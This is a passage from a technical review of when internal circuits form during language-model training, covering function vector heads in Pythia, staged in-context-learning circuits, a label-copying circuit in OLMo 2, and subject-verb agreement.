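In another task, the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17" with a number above 23. Replacing the model's internal representation of "23" improved its answers at step 1,000 but made them worse at the end of training. This happened even in the 410-million-parameter model, which already scored slightly above chance at step 1,000. A component's effect can evidently reverse without a visible dip in accuracy.

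### Function vector heads strengthen gradually

Suppose a prompt lists several countries with their capitals, but not Paris, and ends with "France". The model cannot copy the answer, so it has to infer the task from the examples. *Function vector heads* carry a representation of that task. Adding their average output to a prompt without useful examples can make the model perform the task.

To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used prompts with ten examples whose answers they had shuffled. They replaced one head's output with its average over correctly labelled prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose:

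$$\text{FV score} = P(\text{right answer after replacement}) - P(\text{right answer before}).$$

If the shuffled prompt gives "Paris" a probability of 0.10 and the replacement raises it to 0.25, the head scores 0.15 on that prompt. The scores were averaged over 37 tasks.

In seven Pythia models, induction scores rose sharply around step 1,000. Function-vector (FV) scores appeared at about step 16,000 (34 billion tokens) and kept increasing until training ended at step 143,000. Because that increase spanned more than three doublings of the step count, FV scores developed gradually overall.

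Its starting date is only approximate because Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints per model. Pythia has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps in this period, so a finer measurement would be easy. The published curve averages the strongest 2% of heads (about 20 in the largest model they tracked), so a finer measurement could reveal that individual heads change quickly at different times.

The FV score also depends on the rest of the model. It could rise because later layers become better at using a good task representation that the heads already carried. Inserting the heads' average output from a late checkpoint into an early one would help distinguish this from improvement in the heads themselves. If the early model then performed the task, its later layers could already use the representation, and the heads' output had been the limiting factor.

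Ablations at the end of training show why function vector heads need a separate onset date from induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while keeping the strongest function vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy on tasks learned from examples by about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads reduced accuracy much more. But Olsson and colleagues' score, which compares loss early and late in a text, depended more on induction heads in models with at least 345 million parameters. The two measures of in-context learning therefore track different mechanisms.

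Many function vector (FV) heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction heads may be an early version of FV heads, but a head could also perform both functions and divide its attention between them differently as it develops. Preventing induction heads from forming would test whether FV heads depend on them.

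This might also explain some of the turnover Xu observed among Pythia's induction heads. Several of the original heads ended up attending mainly to the first token in sequences of random tokens, which contain no task to infer. Measuring those heads' FV scores would show whether they had changed function or had stopped doing anything useful.

### Smooth accuracy can hide a change of circuit

Training on a synthetic version of learning from examples produces distinct stages. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) gave a small transformer four labelled items, then a fifth to label. Three tasks assigned different labels to the same items, and the fifth item did not appear among the examples, so the model had to work out which task applied and could not copy an answer.

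With one attention head in each of its two layers, the model passed through three stages:

| Accuracy | What the model used |
|---|---|
| 30–40% | The final item alone, which leaves three possible tasks |
| About 75% | The final item and the labels in the examples |
| 100% | The examples as pairs of items and labels |

The middle stage seems odd, because the model ignores which item each label belongs to. The labels can still help by ruling out an answer. Suppose there are two tasks and $K$ items, and within each task every item has its own label. The final item then has two possible labels. If one of them already belongs to another item in the examples, the other must be correct. With four examples, this happens with probability $4/(K-1)$, and the model otherwise has to guess, so its accuracy should be

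$$\frac{4}{K-1} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{4}{K-1}\right) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{K-1}.$$

The formula gives an accuracy of 79% for 8 items, 63% for 16 and 56% for 32. Models that Minegishi and colleagues restricted to this circuit closely matched these predictions. The formula also explains why models trained with many items skipped the middle stage, which would have been barely more accurate than guessing.

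In the one-head model, the attention patterns changed at the same points as accuracy. With two heads per layer, accuracy rose much more smoothly. One head came to rely on the final item, while the other developed the circuit that uses whole pairs. Around step 30,000, this second head briefly resembled the middle-stage circuit, but accuracy did not jump.

A smooth accuracy curve is therefore poor evidence that the circuits behind it changed gradually. The evidence for a hidden transition is also limited, because the two-head result is based on attention patterns. Ablating the second head before, during and after step 30,000 would show whether the model used the temporary circuit.

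Minegishi and colleagues found a similar arrangement in fully trained GPT-2 XL, where earlier layers connected labels with their examples and later layers attended to the labels. This suggests that something like the final circuit exists in a language model, but doesn't show when that circuit formed.

### The label circuit in OLMo 2

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied a similar task in language models. Each example is a sentence followed by an arbitrary label, such as "foo" for good experiences and "bar" for bad ones, and the model has to label a new sentence. In Qwen3-4B, they traced the process as follows:

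1. Heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the position of its label.
2. At the end of the prompt, other heads compare the new sentence's class with the stored classes and copy the matching label.
3. If no label has appeared twice, the copying heads attend mainly to the first token, and the model usually gives no label. A signal that a label has repeated shifts their attention to the labels.

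They then looked for three related behaviours in checkpoints of OLMo 2, using 30 pairs of prompts at each:

| Behaviour | OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a repeated label | By 21 billion tokens | By 42 billion |
| Withholds a label when none repeats | Between 315 and 839 billion | By 42 billion |
| Chooses the label that fits the class | Never | By 630 billion |

Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit develops copying first, then withholding, then class matching. Each step of this order has support, but neither model shows the whole sequence. The smaller model develops copying before withholding but never learns to match classes. The larger model already has both copying and withholding at the first checkpoint, so it shows only that they come before class matching.

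The onset of withholding in the smaller model is the only one with both a lower and an upper limit. The model gave a label on 60 to 73% of prompts where no label repeated across the first three checkpoints, compared with 3 to 17% across the last three. The difference is clear even with 30 prompts. But the change fell within an interval of 250,000 steps, or 1.4 doublings of training, and could have taken a small part of that interval or all of it. The obvious next step is to test more checkpoints inside it.

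Class matching in the larger model is less certain. At 630 billion tokens, the model was correct on 20 of 30 prompts (67%). If guessing is right 50% of the time, it would score at least that well in about 5% of tests. The average preference for the right label was also positive at the end of training, so chance is a less likely explanation, but testing more prompts would give stronger evidence.

It is also unclear how closely OLMo 2 follows the Qwen mechanism. In OLMo 2 1B, removing the heads that detect repeated labels eliminated copying even at the first checkpoint, as expected. But at the end of training, removing them raised the share of prompts without a repeated label that still received a label from 17% to 73%. The same intervention had the opposite effect in Qwen, so these heads may also help OLMo 2 1B withhold an answer.

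Gao and Gao provide better evidence for why withholding develops by training small transformers on a synthetic version of the task. When retrieving a label was always correct, they found no signal controlling copying. When labels that appeared only once gave no useful information about the answer, four of five seeds learned the task, and all four developed the signal. This supports the proposed reason for the mechanism but doesn't narrow down when it forms in OLMo 2.

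Pythia's early checkpoints cannot help with this task. The 1.4-billion-parameter model performed at chance at all six checkpoints that Gao and Gao tried.

### Subject–verb agreement

A model shows subject–verb agreement when it prefers "The keys are" to "The keys is". *Crosscoding Through Time* reported a large rise in Pythia 1B's accuracy between about steps 64 and 2,000. That interval spans about five doublings of training, so the rise could have been gradual.

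The study used *crosscoders* to look for the internal changes behind it. A crosscoder learns one set of features that can describe the activations of several checkpoints, so researchers can compare how important each feature is at each checkpoint. This helps identify features that appear, persist or disappear between the chosen checkpoints, but it cannot show how quickly they do so. Pythia has public checkpoints at steps 128, 256, 512 and 1,000, so measuring those would narrow the interval without another training run.

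Accuracy on subject-verb agreement should be measured separately for easy and hard sentences. In "The keys are", the noun is next to the verb, so memorised word pairs may be enough. In "The keys near the cabinet are", the nearest noun is singular, so the model has to use the earlier one to choose the verb. If accuracy on the two kinds of sentence improved at different times, the average could hide an abrupt change on the hard sentences or make two separate changes look like one.

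Dahiya and Blondin replaced the model's representation of the distracting noun in the harder sentences. This improved the agreement score by 0.020 at step 256 and 0.022 at the end of training, with no reversal in between. The original representation therefore interfered slightly and steadily, and it does not explain the large improvement in agreement.

Syntactic attention structure might contribute, since it formed abruptly in BERT before grammatical ability improved, but nobody has linked it to this rise in Pythia. Researchers could identify the features that support agreement on the harder sentences and remove them at each of the four intermediate checkpoints. If removing them began to hurt agreement between two neighbouring checkpoints, and the log-probability of the right verb rose over the same interval, agreement would have a proposed mechanism and an onset dated to within one doubling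 of training steps.
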